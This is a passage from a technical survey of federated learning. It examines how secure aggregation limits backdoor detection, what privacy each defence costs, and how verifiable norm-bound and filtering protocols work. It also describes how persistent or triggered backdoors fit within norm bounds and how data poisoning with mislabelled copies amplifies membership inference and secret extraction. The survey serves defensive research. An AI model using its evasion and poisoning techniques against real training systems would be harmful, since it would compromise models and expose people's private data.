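Suppose five clients change the same weight by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9. A server that receives all five numbers can flag the client that sent 9 as suspicious. Under secure aggregation, it receives only the sum, 13, which would be the same whichever client sent the 9. Five honest clients sending 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 would also produce 13, so the server can't determine whether anyone attacked.

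If honest totals are usually around 5, the server may flag an unusual total. But it can only discard the whole round, including four honest contributions, and an attacker who does this repeatedly could stall training. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that the server cannot trace suspect updates to specific clients, and advises designers of new defences to state what kind of system their defences require. A carefully designed backdoor may not produce an unusual total at all. Kairouz and colleagues add that the global model's accuracy, even measured client by client, may not reveal a backdoor.

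### What the sum still reveals

Summing client updates hinders gradient inversion in the same way as using a larger batch. If 100 clients each take one gradient step on 10 images, the average of their updates is the gradient of a batch of 1,000 images. In the tests by Valadi and colleagues, adding a second image to the batch was enough to reduce the reconstruction to noise, so a sum should easily defeat that kind of attack by an honest-but-curious server.

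In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reach a similarly reassuring result for information in general. They estimated that with 20 clients training on CIFAR-10, the sum revealed less than 5% of the information in one client's batch. The leakage shrank with larger batches but grew with the number of rounds.

They also prove an upper limit for a single round, assuming that all clients' data come from the same distribution. If updates behave like Gaussian vectors, the sum of $N$ updates reveals at most about

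$$\frac{d^*}{2}\log_2\frac{N}{N-1}$$

bits about any one of them, where $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which updates vary. (A further term covers updates that aren't Gaussian.) With $d^* = 1{,}000$, the limit is 37 bits for 20 clients and 3.6 bits for 200, so ten times as many clients means about a tenth of the leakage.

However, whether a patient's record was in the training data is a single bit of information, and a sum can reveal that bit even if it hides nearly everything else about a client's data.

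Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested roughly this in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. Their server has two candidates for the update a client sent and must use one round's sum to decide which is right. The other clients' updates act as noise. With census records and a model of only 210 weights, the server's rate of wrongly rejecting either candidate was as low as 0.5%, even with 60 to 90 clients taking part. It did even better with handwritten digits and 7,850 weights. Going from 60 clients to 90 made little difference.

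The number of weights explains why. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two candidate updates, measured relative to the noise from the other clients. If the server balances its two kinds of error, each has a probability of about $\Phi(-\Delta/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the worst pair of updates of bounded size, Ngo and colleagues show that

$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{d/n}$$

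with $d$ weights and $n$ other clients. Keeping $\Delta$ down to 1, which would still let the server guess correctly 69% of the time, therefore takes at least $4d$ other clients. That is 31,400 for the digit model and four million for a model with a million weights, far more than the 5,000 phones of a large training round.

This is a worst case, because the server picked the most distinguishable pair it could find among thousands of simulated updates and knew both exactly. Two updates that differ only because one patient's record is missing would usually be much closer together. The two studies also disagree less than their titles suggest, since leakage in both depends on the ratio of dimensions to clients. Elkordy and colleagues ask how much of a client's data leaks on average, while Ngo and colleagues ask whether any client could be badly exposed.

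Summing client updates gives little protection even against ordinary membership inference when there are few clients. In *Cronus*, Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019) attacked plain federated averaging with four clients, using an attacker who already knew half of a client's records. The table gives the percentage of guesses that were correct, where 50% is chance.

| Data set | From one client's update | From the combined update |
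|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 77.1% | 74.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 64.8% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.9% | 76.8% |

The sum does hide which client holds the record here, but the attacker still learns that some client does. That may matter a great deal to a group of hospitals, but a patient whose diagnosis leaks may not care which hospital it came from. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) likewise warns that secure aggregation does not itself limit what a released result reveals about a donor.

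All of these servers follow the protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) presents attacks by a malicious server that work no matter how many clients are in the sum.

### Telling clients apart over many rounds

A server that sees only the sum of the clients' updates can still work out what each client sent if different clients take part in different rounds. Suppose A and B together send 10, A and C send 10, and B and C send 2. If each client sends the same value every time, A must be sending 9 and the others 1 each. The server can use this same calculation to find an attacker, if a high value is a sign of poisoning, or to find a certain patient's hospital, if a high value is a sign that the patient's record was in the data.

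Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, built both an attack and a defence on this. Real updates change from round to round, and separating millions of weights would accumulate errors, so their server learns a linear score that indicates whether an update has the property in question. Because the score is linear, the score of a sum is the sum of the clients' scores, and the server only has to separate one number per client. The server follows the protocol throughout, and clients can't detect the attack.

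In the main tests, 10 of 50 clients took part in each of 300 rounds, and five clients had the property. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged clients that had the property) and recall (the share of clients with the property that were flagged). Flagging every client would score 0.18. Their method scored 0.79 and 0.86 in two of the membership tests, and they report a lowest score of 0.69 across all scenarios. It also found clients that reversed their updates or trained the model to make more errors. These attacks are much cruder than backdoors, and Kerkouche and colleagues leave backdoor detection to future work.

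The method needed about two rounds per client to settle, so it wouldn't work on phones that join once. It also wouldn't work on hospitals that all join every round, because the server would keep getting the sum of the same clients' updates. The risk is in systems where a moderate number of clients return in changing combinations.

Membership inference got harder as clients had more data, because each record had less influence on the update, but poison detection hardly got worse. A server might therefore catch crude attackers from summed updates while learning little about individual records. It is unknown whether it could catch a subtle backdoor this way.

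### The privacy cost of each kind of detection

Most defences don't need everything they get to see. The table lists what the rules described earlier actually use.

| Defence | What the rule needs |
|---|---|
| Norm bounding | The length of each update |
| Multi-Krum | The distance between each pair of updates |
| FLAME | Angles between updates, and their lengths |
| DeepSight | Each client's model, to examine its parameters and predictions |
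| FLShield, CrowdGuard | Results of candidate models on other clients' data |
| Repair after training | The global model and some clean data |

For 30 clients, Multi-Krum needs only the 435 pairwise distances between their updates, but a server that runs it without encryption sees all 30 updates in full. Most of the privacy loss from such filters comes from exposing information the filter doesn't need, and cryptographic protocols can prevent much of that exposure. Some privacy loss would remain, because the distances alone can suggest which hospitals have similar patients.

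If clients trust the server, it can filter their updates in the clear without compromising their privacy, but the filter's output can still expose them to one another. Krum is the extreme case because it adds a single client's update to the old global model to produce the next one. Any client that receives both models can subtract them and recover that update exactly, but can't tell who sent it. Multi-Krum averages several updates, but keeping 10 of 20 instead of all 20 still roughly doubles Elkordy and colleagues' upper bound on what the average reveals about each update.

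Validation by other clients creates a different privacy risk. A client normally receives only the global model, but a validator may receive a model that one other client trained. It could then attempt the attacks on single updates described above, using its own records for comparison. In the NIST exercise, an attacker helped by one colluding client inferred membership just by querying clients' models. A system can limit the exposure by having validators test averages of several models, although this dilutes the backdoor they are looking for. It could also run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides the model from the device's owner. Kairouz and colleagues discuss using such hardware to hide models from clients during training, but warn that phones may lack it or have versions that are too weak.

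Other defences need data that resembles the clients' data. Kerkouche and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training images for their server, and suggest that a server without such data could generate some from the finished global model. The server would train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network classifies as real. The global model would serve as the second network.

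A malicious client can use much the same technique to attack privacy. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied a client that uses a GAN to reconstruct images of a class it doesn't have, in *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks*. The result is harmless if the class is "handwritten 3", but in face recognition, where each class is a person, it may be someone's face. A defence that produces realistic training data has therefore carried out part of a privacy attack. Kairouz and colleagues mention training the generator with differential privacy as a safer way to find bugs in clients' data. A backdoor defence could do the same, but the data it generates would be less realistic.

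### When robust aggregation also protects privacy

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether a filter could stop the GAN attack. The attacker has to send manipulated updates to draw out the images, so a rule that removes unusual updates might also protect privacy. They compared existing rules with their own, InferGuard, which computes the median $g_{\text{med}}$ of each weight's updates and accepts client $i$'s update $g_i$ only if

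$$\lVert g_i - g_{\text{med}}\rVert_2 \le \lambda \lVert g_{\text{med}}\rVert_2$$

The setup had ten clients, one of them malicious, and a trusted server. The table shows how closely the attacker's images resembled real ones, measured by SSIM, where 1 means identical. FLTrust is a rule that compares each client's update with one the server computes from its own clean data.

| Data set | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | Median | FLTrust | InferGuard |
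|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| AT&T (faces) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| SVHN | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Multi-Krum made the reconstructions worse on two data sets and better on three. On MNIST it accepted the malicious update in almost every round. When a filter accepts the attacker's update and discards those of honest clients, the attacker's share of the average grows, which probably explains why filtering can do more harm than not filtering.

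InferGuard did best on every data set, but with a different $\lambda$ for each, between 1.2 and 3.0. It lost most of its advantage on MNIST when the attacker kept each weight close to the global model's, which raised the similarity from 0.22 to 0.48, compared with 0.50 for plain averaging.

The results for membership inference were more consistent. On a set of location records, a malicious client guessed correctly 70% of the time under plain averaging, 63% to 67% under the existing robust rules and 61% under InferGuard. Most of the rules lowered the model's accuracy little or not at all, though Multi-Krum lowered it from 65% to 58%. The attacker judged only 300 records, so chance could shift any of its success rates by about three percentage points. The drop to 61% is probably real, but the differences between the other rules may be due to chance.

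Chang and colleagues got a much larger reduction by changing what clients share. In Cronus, clients send their models' predictions on a public set of unlabelled examples instead of the models' weights. For each example, the server finds the direction in which the predictions differ most, removes the predictions furthest out in that direction, and averages the rest. Clients then train on these averages and their own data.

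For a task with ten classes, the server filters vectors of ten numbers instead of millions, which makes outliers much easier to find. Predictions also reveal less about the training data than weights do. On CIFAR-10, membership inference from one client's contribution fell from 79.9% to 57.0%, and on the shopping records from 77.1% to 54.6%. The server can therefore inspect individual contributions with fairly little loss of privacy.

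Cronus also resisted poisoning. The strongest attack cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88.4% to 11.3% under plain averaging, but only from 80.1% to 78.0% under Cronus. Without an attack, Cronus was about eight percentage points less accurate than plain averaging, and it needs suitable public data. Because Chang and colleagues changed both the shared information and the aggregation rule, their tests don't show how much privacy the robust rule adds by itself.

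Neither study tested a backdoor. Chang and colleagues used attacks that ruin the whole model, and not all the rules that reduced inference in Xu and colleagues' study are good backdoor defences. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, found that the median and the trimmed mean (which drops extreme values before averaging) cannot effectively stop attackers who poison over many rounds.

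Very few studies seem to test a privacy attack both with and without a backdoor defence. The comparison by Xu and colleagues comes closest to filling the gap that Duddu and colleagues noted in 2023, but it leaves out FLAME, DeepSight and FreqFed, three filters designed to stop backdoors. It also assumes a trusted server, so it can't measure how much privacy clients lose when a filter makes their updates visible.

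## Protocols that check updates without revealing them

Some protocols let the server enforce a rule on each client's update while keeping the update hidden. The rule can range from a length limit to a complete filter, and the protocol stops only the backdoors that the rule would stop. The protocols with the least overhead enforce a length limit, which blocks oversized updates but not an attacker who takes part often and stays within the limit.

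### Proofs of length

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, use such proofs to enforce norm bounds under secure aggregation. A client first commits to each weight $w$ of its update by sending the pair

$$(g^{w}h^{r},\; g^{r})$$

Here $r$ is the client's random mask for that weight, and $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a group in which computing logarithms is infeasible in general. The pair hides $w$ and prevents the client from changing it afterwards. When the server multiplies all the clients' commitments, the exponents add up. As in ordinary secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of the masks. It uses that sum to remove the $h$ part, which leaves $g$ raised to the sum of the weights. The sum of the weights is small enough for the server to find by search.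 The second half of each pair lets the server check that the masks add up to the total it received.

The client also proves that each weight is within the allowed range. To bound the length of the whole update, it commits to the square of every weight and proves that the squares are correct and their sum is small enough. The limit on single weights is still necessary because the arithmetic wraps around, so a client could otherwise hide a huge weight whose square counts as a small number. If all sums are modulo 100, as in the earlier masking example, a weight of 10 has a square of 100, which counts as 0.

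The server also has to choose the bound without seeing the updates. Lycklama and colleagues have clients report the lengths of their updates and set the bound at 1.5 times the median. Clients don't have to prove that their reports are accurate, since a small minority of false reports can't move the median far. The server learns the reported lengths, which the researchers consider a marginal loss of privacy.

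The proofs are large and slow to create. For 262,000 weights, a client sends 51 MB to prove a limit on each weight (48 times the size of the plain update) and 75 MB to prove a limit on total length (72 times). Creating either proof takes over two and a half minutes on a fast machine and roughly eight to nine minutes on a slower one.

To save time, the server can check a random selection of weights, chosen after the clients have committed to their updates. If a malicious update breaks the limit in 0.5% of its weights, checking about 3,700 weights will miss it once in 100 million attempts. This cuts the proof time from 154 seconds to 9. A full training run with 273,000 weights took 57 minutes with plain secure aggregation and 348 minutes with random checks. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that checking every weight would have taken about four days.

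A client that changes only a few weights could evade the random checks. Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, are more concerned about a similar shortcut in another system, because a large change to one or a few weights can corrupt a model. The shortcut also fails when the limit is on the update's total length, because a single huge weight can make the sum of squares wrap around.

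ACORN removes most of the extra traffic by having each client commit to its whole update in 256 bits instead of to each weight separately. With 1,000 clients and 262,000 weights, each client sends about 1.03 MB, almost the same as in secure aggregation without any check. The computation is still substantial, taking up to 80 seconds on a laptop for 250,000 weights.

The server also needs a way to continue when a proof fails. The masks cancel only if every update is in the sum, so in the basic version, ACORN-detect, one cheater forces the server to abandon the round. Bell and colleagues say the same of RoFL, although Lycklama and colleagues describe a server that discards invalid updates and continues. If Bell and colleagues are right, an attacker who can't plant a backdoor can still stall training.

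A second version, ACORN-robust, identifies cheating clients and removes them. Any two clients that share a mask both commit to it, so a mismatch shows that one of them is cheating. Each client sends 1.35 MB if up to 5% of clients are malicious and 14 MB if up to a third are. The number of communication rounds grows logarithmically with the number of clients, and the privacy proof assumes an honest-but-curious server. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) needs only three communication rounds and guarantees that the server obtains the sum of the valid updates, but the checks it describes are again norm bounds.

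### Clients that check one another

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the clients as verifiers, which allows rules besides a length limit. It uses secret sharing. To share the number 7, a client picks a random line that equals 7 at $x = 0$, such as $7 + 3x$, and gives three other clients its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these values determine the line and so the secret. One value alone reveals nothing if the arithmetic is modular. If another client shares the number 2 with the line $2 + 5x$, the same three clients receive 7, 12 and 17. Adding each client's two shares gives 17, 25 and 33, which lie on the line $9 + 8x$, and 9 is the sum of the secrets.

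In EIFFeL, each client shares its update this way, along with a proof that the update obeys the rule. The other clients turn their shares of the proof into short summaries, which the server combines to check whether the update passed. The clients then add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs the total. Using a curve with more bends instead of a line protects against larger groups of colluding clients, and an error-correcting code recovers the right answer when some clients send false shares. The guarantees hold if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious.

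EIFFeL can check each update against any rule built from additions and multiplications on that update and public values. For example, the server can require each update to resemble a gradient that it computed from public data. But the rule can't compare updates with one another, as Krum and FLAME do.

Every client handles a share of every other client's update, so the amount of data each client transfers rises steeply with the number of clients. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, each client transfers 132 MB for an update of 10,000 weights. Bell and colleagues extrapolate this to 240 GB for 1,000 clients and 262,000 weights. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore compress the updates first. On CIFAR-10, they reduced 273,000 weights to 10,000 numbers, which lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points.

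RoFL and EIFFeL hide updates even from a server that breaks the protocol. However, Hou, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *PriRoAgg* that in practice this protects only against an honest-but-curious server, since a malicious one can still tamper with the model it sends out. Bell and colleagues suggest that clients compare hashes (short fingerprints) of the models they received. This would expose a server that sends different models to different clients, but not one that sends everyone the same tampered model.

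### Why a backdoor can fit within the bound

A norm proof checks an update's length but not its direction. With a bound of 5, an honest update of (3, 4) and a malicious one of (4, −3) both pass, although they are at right angles. If one client in 100 sends (4, −3) every round, it moves the average by only (0.04, −0.03) per round. After 200 rounds, these shifts add up to (8, −6), twice the maximum length of a single update, unless the honest clients' updates counteract them.

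Whether honest clients counteract a backdoor depends on their data. Lycklama and colleagues compared backdoors on common inputs, such as reading 7s as 1s, with backdoors on rare ones, such as reading only European-style 7s as 1s. One malicious client took part in every round, and the server used the median-based bound. The backdoors on common inputs never succeeded more than 10% of the time. Those on rare inputs reached 50% success after 75 rounds on digits and after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor targeted photographs of one airline's planes. An attacker who took part in only one round failed in both cases.

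An attacker can make common inputs rare by adding a pattern of pixels to them. When Lycklama and colleagues added one to common images, the backdoor's success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. In tests by Hou and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, a triggered backdoor succeeded 94% of the time without a defence and 100% under the norm checks of EIFFeL and RoFL. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report better defence results, but they tested backdoors on ordinary 7s and green cars, which are easier to defend against.

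The persistent attacks exploit the same memorisation of rare examples that helps membership inference. Any bound tight enough to stop them would also make it harder for the model to learn from unusual but honest data. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that regularisation or differential privacy (DP) might help with both problems, but did not test this.

They still consider norm bounds worthwhile for phones, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of them to take part consistently. That argument doesn't apply to hospitals that take part in every round. Success also depended on the number of malicious clients. In digit recognition, the attack on common inputs almost never succeeded when two of the 30 clients in each round were malicious, but it succeeded more than half the time when eight were.

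### Sums over small random groups

The server can divide clients into several random groups, compute a secure sum for each group instead of one for all clients, and compare the sums. An attacker's update then stands out more because fewer honest updates dilute it, but each client's update is also hidden among fewer others.

Suppose 100 clients include five malicious ones, and the server divides them at random into groups of 5 or 20. For groups of 5, the chance that a given group is clean is

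$$\frac{\binom{95}{5}}{\binom{100}{5}} \approx 0.77$$

The table compares the two sizes. Its last row applies Elkordy and colleagues' upper limit, described in the previous section, to updates that vary in 1,000 independent directions.

| | Groups of 5 | Groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 20 | 5 |
| Chance that a given group is clean | 77% | 32% |
| Average number of clean groups | 15.4 | 1.6 |
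| Chance that most groups are clean | 100% | 8% |
| Honest clients lost if the server drops every tainted group (average) | 18 | 63 |
| Clients hidden in each sum | 5 | 20 |
| Limit on leakage about one update | 161 bits | 37 bits |

With groups of 5, the attackers can taint at most five of the 20 groups, so a median of the group sums always has a clean majority. With groups of 20, the median has a clean majority in only 8% of rounds. In about 4% of rounds, each of the five groups contains exactly one attacker, so none of the groups stands out. However, small groups give up much of the privacy that secure aggregation provides, since a sum over all 100 clients would have a leakage limit of only 7 bits.

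*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) limits this loss by revealing only the leading digits of each group's sum. If two sums are 1,312 and 9,847, the server might see only 1,000 and 9,000, enough to notice that one is far larger. The server drops abnormal groups and adds up the rest. Neither the clients nor the server can tell who is in which group before the clients upload their updates. Otherwise, colluding attackers could adjust their updates until all the group sums looked alike.

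Hiding the groups from the server also protects privacy over many rounds. If the server had the group assignments, it could use Kerkouche and colleagues' method to tell clients apart, and it would have 20 sums per round instead of one.

SAFELearning needs less computation than the original secure aggregation because clients exchange secrets only within their own group. In tests on CIFAR-10, it usually reduced the backdoor's success to zero when there were few attackers. However, Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers must scale up their updates even when attacking over many rounds. The persistent attacks on rare inputs described above contradict this assumption, so SAFELearning is better understood as a defence against oversized updates.

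*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses random groups, or buckets, mainly to prove tighter error bounds. The server averages the updates in each bucket and applies a robust estimator to the averages. If every bucket runs its own secure aggregation, the server sees only these averages. The part of the error bound that comes from attackers is smaller than it is when the server takes the median of each weight. The reduction is by a factor of the square root of the number of weights, which is 1,000 for a model with a million weights.

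The proof assumes a type of loss function that ordinary neural networks don't have and a server that doesn't collude with any client. It bounds how far the trained model can be from the best one, but a model within that bound may still contain a small backdoor. The running time of one of the estimators grows with the cube of the number of weights, although Zhu and colleagues point to faster variants.

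### A robust centre from repeated sums

Pillutla and colleagues (2019) approximate the geometric median, described earlier, using only secure sums. The server publishes a current guess $z$. Each client computes a weight $\omega_i$ that falls with the distance between its update $x_i$ and the guess, and the server then calculates a weighted average:

$$\omega_i = \frac{1}{\lVert x_i - z\rVert_2}, \qquad z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i \omega_i x_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

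The server receives both sums through secure aggregation, so it never sees an individual update. For the updates 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 from the previous section, the ordinary average is 2.6. Starting from 2.6, the estimate moves to 1.47 after one pass and 1.12 after two, close to the median of 1. Each pass requires another secure aggregation and reveals another weighted sum to the server.

The method relies on clients to compute their own weights honestly. In the first pass, the client whose value is 9 should report a weight of about 0.16. If it reports 100 instead, the result rises to 8.8.

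Hou and colleagues close this gap by making clients prove that their weights are correct. Their version makes a single pass that starts from zero, so a client's weight is 1 divided by the length of its update, and every weighted update has length 1. This stops a client from gaining influence by sending a longer update, but a backdoored update still counts as much as an honest one. They use this version against attacks that ruin the whole model and a different rule against backdoors.

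To defend against backdoors, they have clients vote on the direction of each weight's update. The server learns the sum of the updates for that weight and how many of them would increase it. If enough clients agree on a direction, the server applies the sum. If the vote is too close, it applies the sum with its sign reversed, on the assumption that attackers are opposing honest clients on that weight. The threshold as printed would never cause a reversal in their tests, because with ten clients it is four votes and the larger side always has at least five. They presumably used the margin between the two sides in the experiments instead.

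The vote worked much better than the norm checks. On Fashion-MNIST, with ten clients, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 94% to 0%. On CIFAR-10, with 40 clients, two backdoors succeeded 62% of the time without a defence, 25% to 43% under norm checks and 12% to 13% under the vote. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most one percentage point. However, all clients had similar data. If their data varied more, honest clients would disagree more often, and the rule might reverse useful changes.

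Hou and colleagues call their standard "aggregated privacy", which means the server learns only sums of fixed functions of the updates. These sums can still reveal something about individual clients. For example, if all ten clients vote to increase a weight, the server knows how each voted.

### Filters on hidden updates

Filters such as FLAME and Multi-Krum compare every pair of updates, which is much harder to do without revealing the updates. BREA runs Multi-Krum with a single server by secret-sharing the updates among the clients, but it reveals all the pairwise distances to the server. The server can't reconstruct an update with a million weights from a few distances, but if it controls one client, it could submit a guess at another client's update and learn how close the guess is. It could use this to test whether a record was in the other client's data.

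With two servers, each client can split its update into two random-looking parts and send one to each server. For example, it might split 7 into 31 and 76, which add up to 7 modulo 100. The servers can add hidden numbers on their own, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. Comparing every pair among 32 updates of 11 million weights takes 496 comparisons and about 5.5 billion multiplications. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* reports that a private version of FLAME took 14,840 seconds to run one such round and sent more than 17,000 GB between the servers.

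The framework reduces this to about 133 seconds and under 4 GB by shrinking each update to about 2,300 numbers before comparing updates. Each of these numbers is the sum of all the weights with random plus and minus signs, so the servers can compute it without exchanging messages. This compression roughly preserves the distances between updates, and the count of numbers needed depends on how many clients there are, not the size of the model. The servers then add up the accepted updates at full size. Because compression may let some malicious updates through, they also scale down any accepted update that is longer than the median.

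Compression hardly changed how well FLAME worked. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the clients malicious, one backdoor succeeded 2.1% of the time under the original filter and 1.9% under the compressed one. A backdoor on rare inputs succeeded 4% of the time under both. The researchers ran these tests without the privacy layer to save time. FoolsGold, another filter, accepted every malicious model, and the first backdoor succeeded 92% of the time. The compressed version also accepted them all, but shortening the updates reduced the success rate to 2.7%.

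The strongest attackers in these tests tried to ruin the model rather than plant a backdoor. The worst-case attacker that Fenaux and colleagues studied got backdoors past the ordinary version of FLAME, and hiding the updates from the server does nothing to stop them.

Two-server systems also depend on the servers not colluding, since together they could read every update. Lycklama and colleagues report from conversations with industry that organisations have struggled to put this into practice. ELSA, a two-server system from 2023, enforces a norm bound instead of running a filter, and keeps updates private as long as one server is honest.

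A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, lets a single server check updates without seeing them. The chip signs a statement showing which program it is running, and clients encrypt their updates so that only this program can read them. The program can run any filter and release only the new model. This usually takes much less computation than working on hidden numbers, but clients have to trust the chip's maker. The server's operator may also learn something from the program's timing or memory use. And the hardware can't protect what the filter releases, such as the single update that Krum selects.

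### How the routes compare

For phones, ACORN adds the least overhead to ordinary secure aggregation, and choosing clients at random makes persistent attacks harder. In a federation of a few hospitals, a norm bound would help less, but two independent servers may be easier to arrange. The table leaves out the final sum of the updates, which every approach reveals and which can leak private data on its own.

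| Route | What clients must trust | What else the server learns | Reported cost | Effect on backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Limited collusion among clients | Reported lengths, and who fails the check | 51 to 75 MB per client for 262,000 weights | Stops one-round attacks, but not persistent ones on rare inputs |
| EIFFeL | Fewer than a third of clients malicious | Who fails the check | 132 MB per client for 10,000 weights | Works on common inputs, failed against a pixel trigger |
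| ACORN | For ACORN-robust, an honest-but-curious server | Who fails the check | 1.0 to 1.4 MB per client for 262,000 weights, with 5% malicious | Same limits as other norm bounds |
| SAFELearning | An honest-but-curious server, and an authority that verifies identities | Leading digits of group sums | Less computation than the original secure aggregation | Stops oversized updates from a few attackers |
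| Bucketing | No collusion between server and clients | Average of each group | Heavy server computation in some versions | Limits total error, with no specific guarantee for backdoors |
| Geometric median | Clients that report honest weights | A weighted sum and a total weight per pass | One secure aggregation per pass | Fails if attackers lie about their weights |
| PriRoAgg (vote) | An honest-but-curious server, and up to 30% colluding clients in the tests | Votes for each weight | Less traffic per client than EIFFeL as clients increase | 0% to 13% success when clients had similar data |
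| Private FLAME | Two servers that don't collude | Which updates passed | 14,840 seconds per round, or 133 with compression | 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10, but stronger attacks defeat FLAME |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's maker | Possibly timing and memory use | Usually far less than computing on hidden numbers | Same as the filter it runs |

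## Attacks that combine poisoning with privacy inference

The protocols in the previous section hide clients' updates and can limit their length, but clients still choose what to train on. A malicious client can therefore poison the model so that it leaks more about other people's data, then look for the leaked information in the global model that every client receives. A malicious server can do something similar by tampering with the model it sends out. Other attackers infer private information first, then use it to plant a better backdoor.

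Differential privacy (DP) should stop some of these attacks, because its guarantee also holds for poisoned data sets. The protection applies only to the unit of data that the guarantee covers, and only if someone the attacker doesn't control adds the noise.

### Mislabelled copies of a record

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed how poisoning can help membership inference in centralised training. The attacker adds a little data to the training set once and can then only query the finished model. For example, the attacker may have a picture of a ship and want to know whether it was in the training data.

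To infer whether a particular picture of a ship is in the training data, the attacker adds several copies of it with the same wrong label, such as "frog". The model learns to label the picture "frog", but it gives "ship" a noticeably higher probability if the correctly labelled original is also in the training data. Correctly labelled copies would shrink this difference, because the model would then recognise the ship whether or not the original was there.

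The principle is easiest to see in a classifier that takes a majority vote among the three training examples closest to an input. To test whether a picture labelled "ship" is in the training data, the attacker adds two exact copies, one labelled "ship" and one labelled "frog", and a very slightly altered copy labelled "frog". If the original is in the data, the three closest examples are the original and the two exact copies, and "ship" wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the altered copy gets the third vote and "frog" wins, so the model's answer reveals membership with certainty.

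The effect is less clear-cut in neural networks, but still large. In one example from CIFAR-10, the model's confidence in the label "ship" was between 99.98% and 100% without poisoning, whether or not the picture was in the training data. With 16 mislabelled copies added, it was at most 2.4% if the original was absent and between 0.4% and 28.5% if it was present. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the original was in the training data.

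Tramèr and colleagues repeated this for 250 target pictures, in training sets of about 25,000. They set the attack's threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of pictures that were not in the training data. At that threshold, the attack found 7% of the members without poisoning and 59% with eight copies of each target. To find half of the members, an attacker had to wrongly flag 24% of non-members without poisoning, but only 0.05% with it.

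The pictures that had been safest lost the most privacy. Among the 5% that were hardest to identify, the share of members found rose from 0.1% to 43% with four mislabelled copies of each. Membership inference usually threatens unusual records, and the mislabelled copies make an ordinary record unusual. The poisoning also noticeably reduced test accuracy, from 92% to 88%, when the researchers attacked all 250 targets at once.

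The same approach also helped attackers infer personal attributes and extract secret text. When an attacker knew everything in a person's census record except their gender, poisoning raised the share of women the attacker identified from 1% to 30%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. To extract a six-digit secret from a language model, an attacker who could choose the text before the secret and add 64 poisoned passages needed a median of 230 guesses, compared with 9,018 without poisoning.

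Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, attacked a whole class without knowing any of its training examples. They mislabelled 1,000 of their own aeroplane pictures and added them to 10,000 clean training images. The model could no longer rely on what aeroplanes have in common, so it memorised details of individual pictures. The AUC of membership inference on aeroplanes rose from 0.69 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing. A subtler version alters correctly labelled pictures slightly so that the model treats them as aeroplanes. This version matters most where people check the labels, but nobody checks the labels on a federated client's private data.

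### What differential privacy guarantees on poisoned data

DP protects a record whatever the rest of the data contains, so the privacy guarantee stays at $\varepsilon$ however many mislabelled copies the attacker adds. But the robustness certificates described earlier weaken as the number of poisoned records grows.

The definition also limits how well any membership attack can do. If the set of outcomes $A$ is "the attacker says the record was in the training data", then

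$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$$

With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible $\delta$, the attacker can find at most 0.3% of members at $\varepsilon = 1$, 5.5% at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 40% at $\varepsilon = 6$. The 59% that Tramèr and colleagues reached is impossible below an $\varepsilon$ of about 6.4. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula no longer rules out any result at this false positive rate.

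Poisoning makes large values of $\varepsilon$ more dangerous than earlier tests suggest. In tests by Naseri and colleagues, the noise added at $\varepsilon = 8.6$ disrupted membership inference. That noise might not be enough against an attacker who first uses poisoning to make a record more influential, which brings the leakage closer to the maximum that the differential privacy guarantee allows.

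Tramèr and colleagues tested a limit on each example's loss, which resembles DP's clipping without the noise. They did not train a model with DP. A moderate limit removed most of the benefit of mislabelled copies but left the ordinary attack effective. A very tight limit brought the ordinary attack close to guessing and lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, but poisoning could still triple the attack's success.

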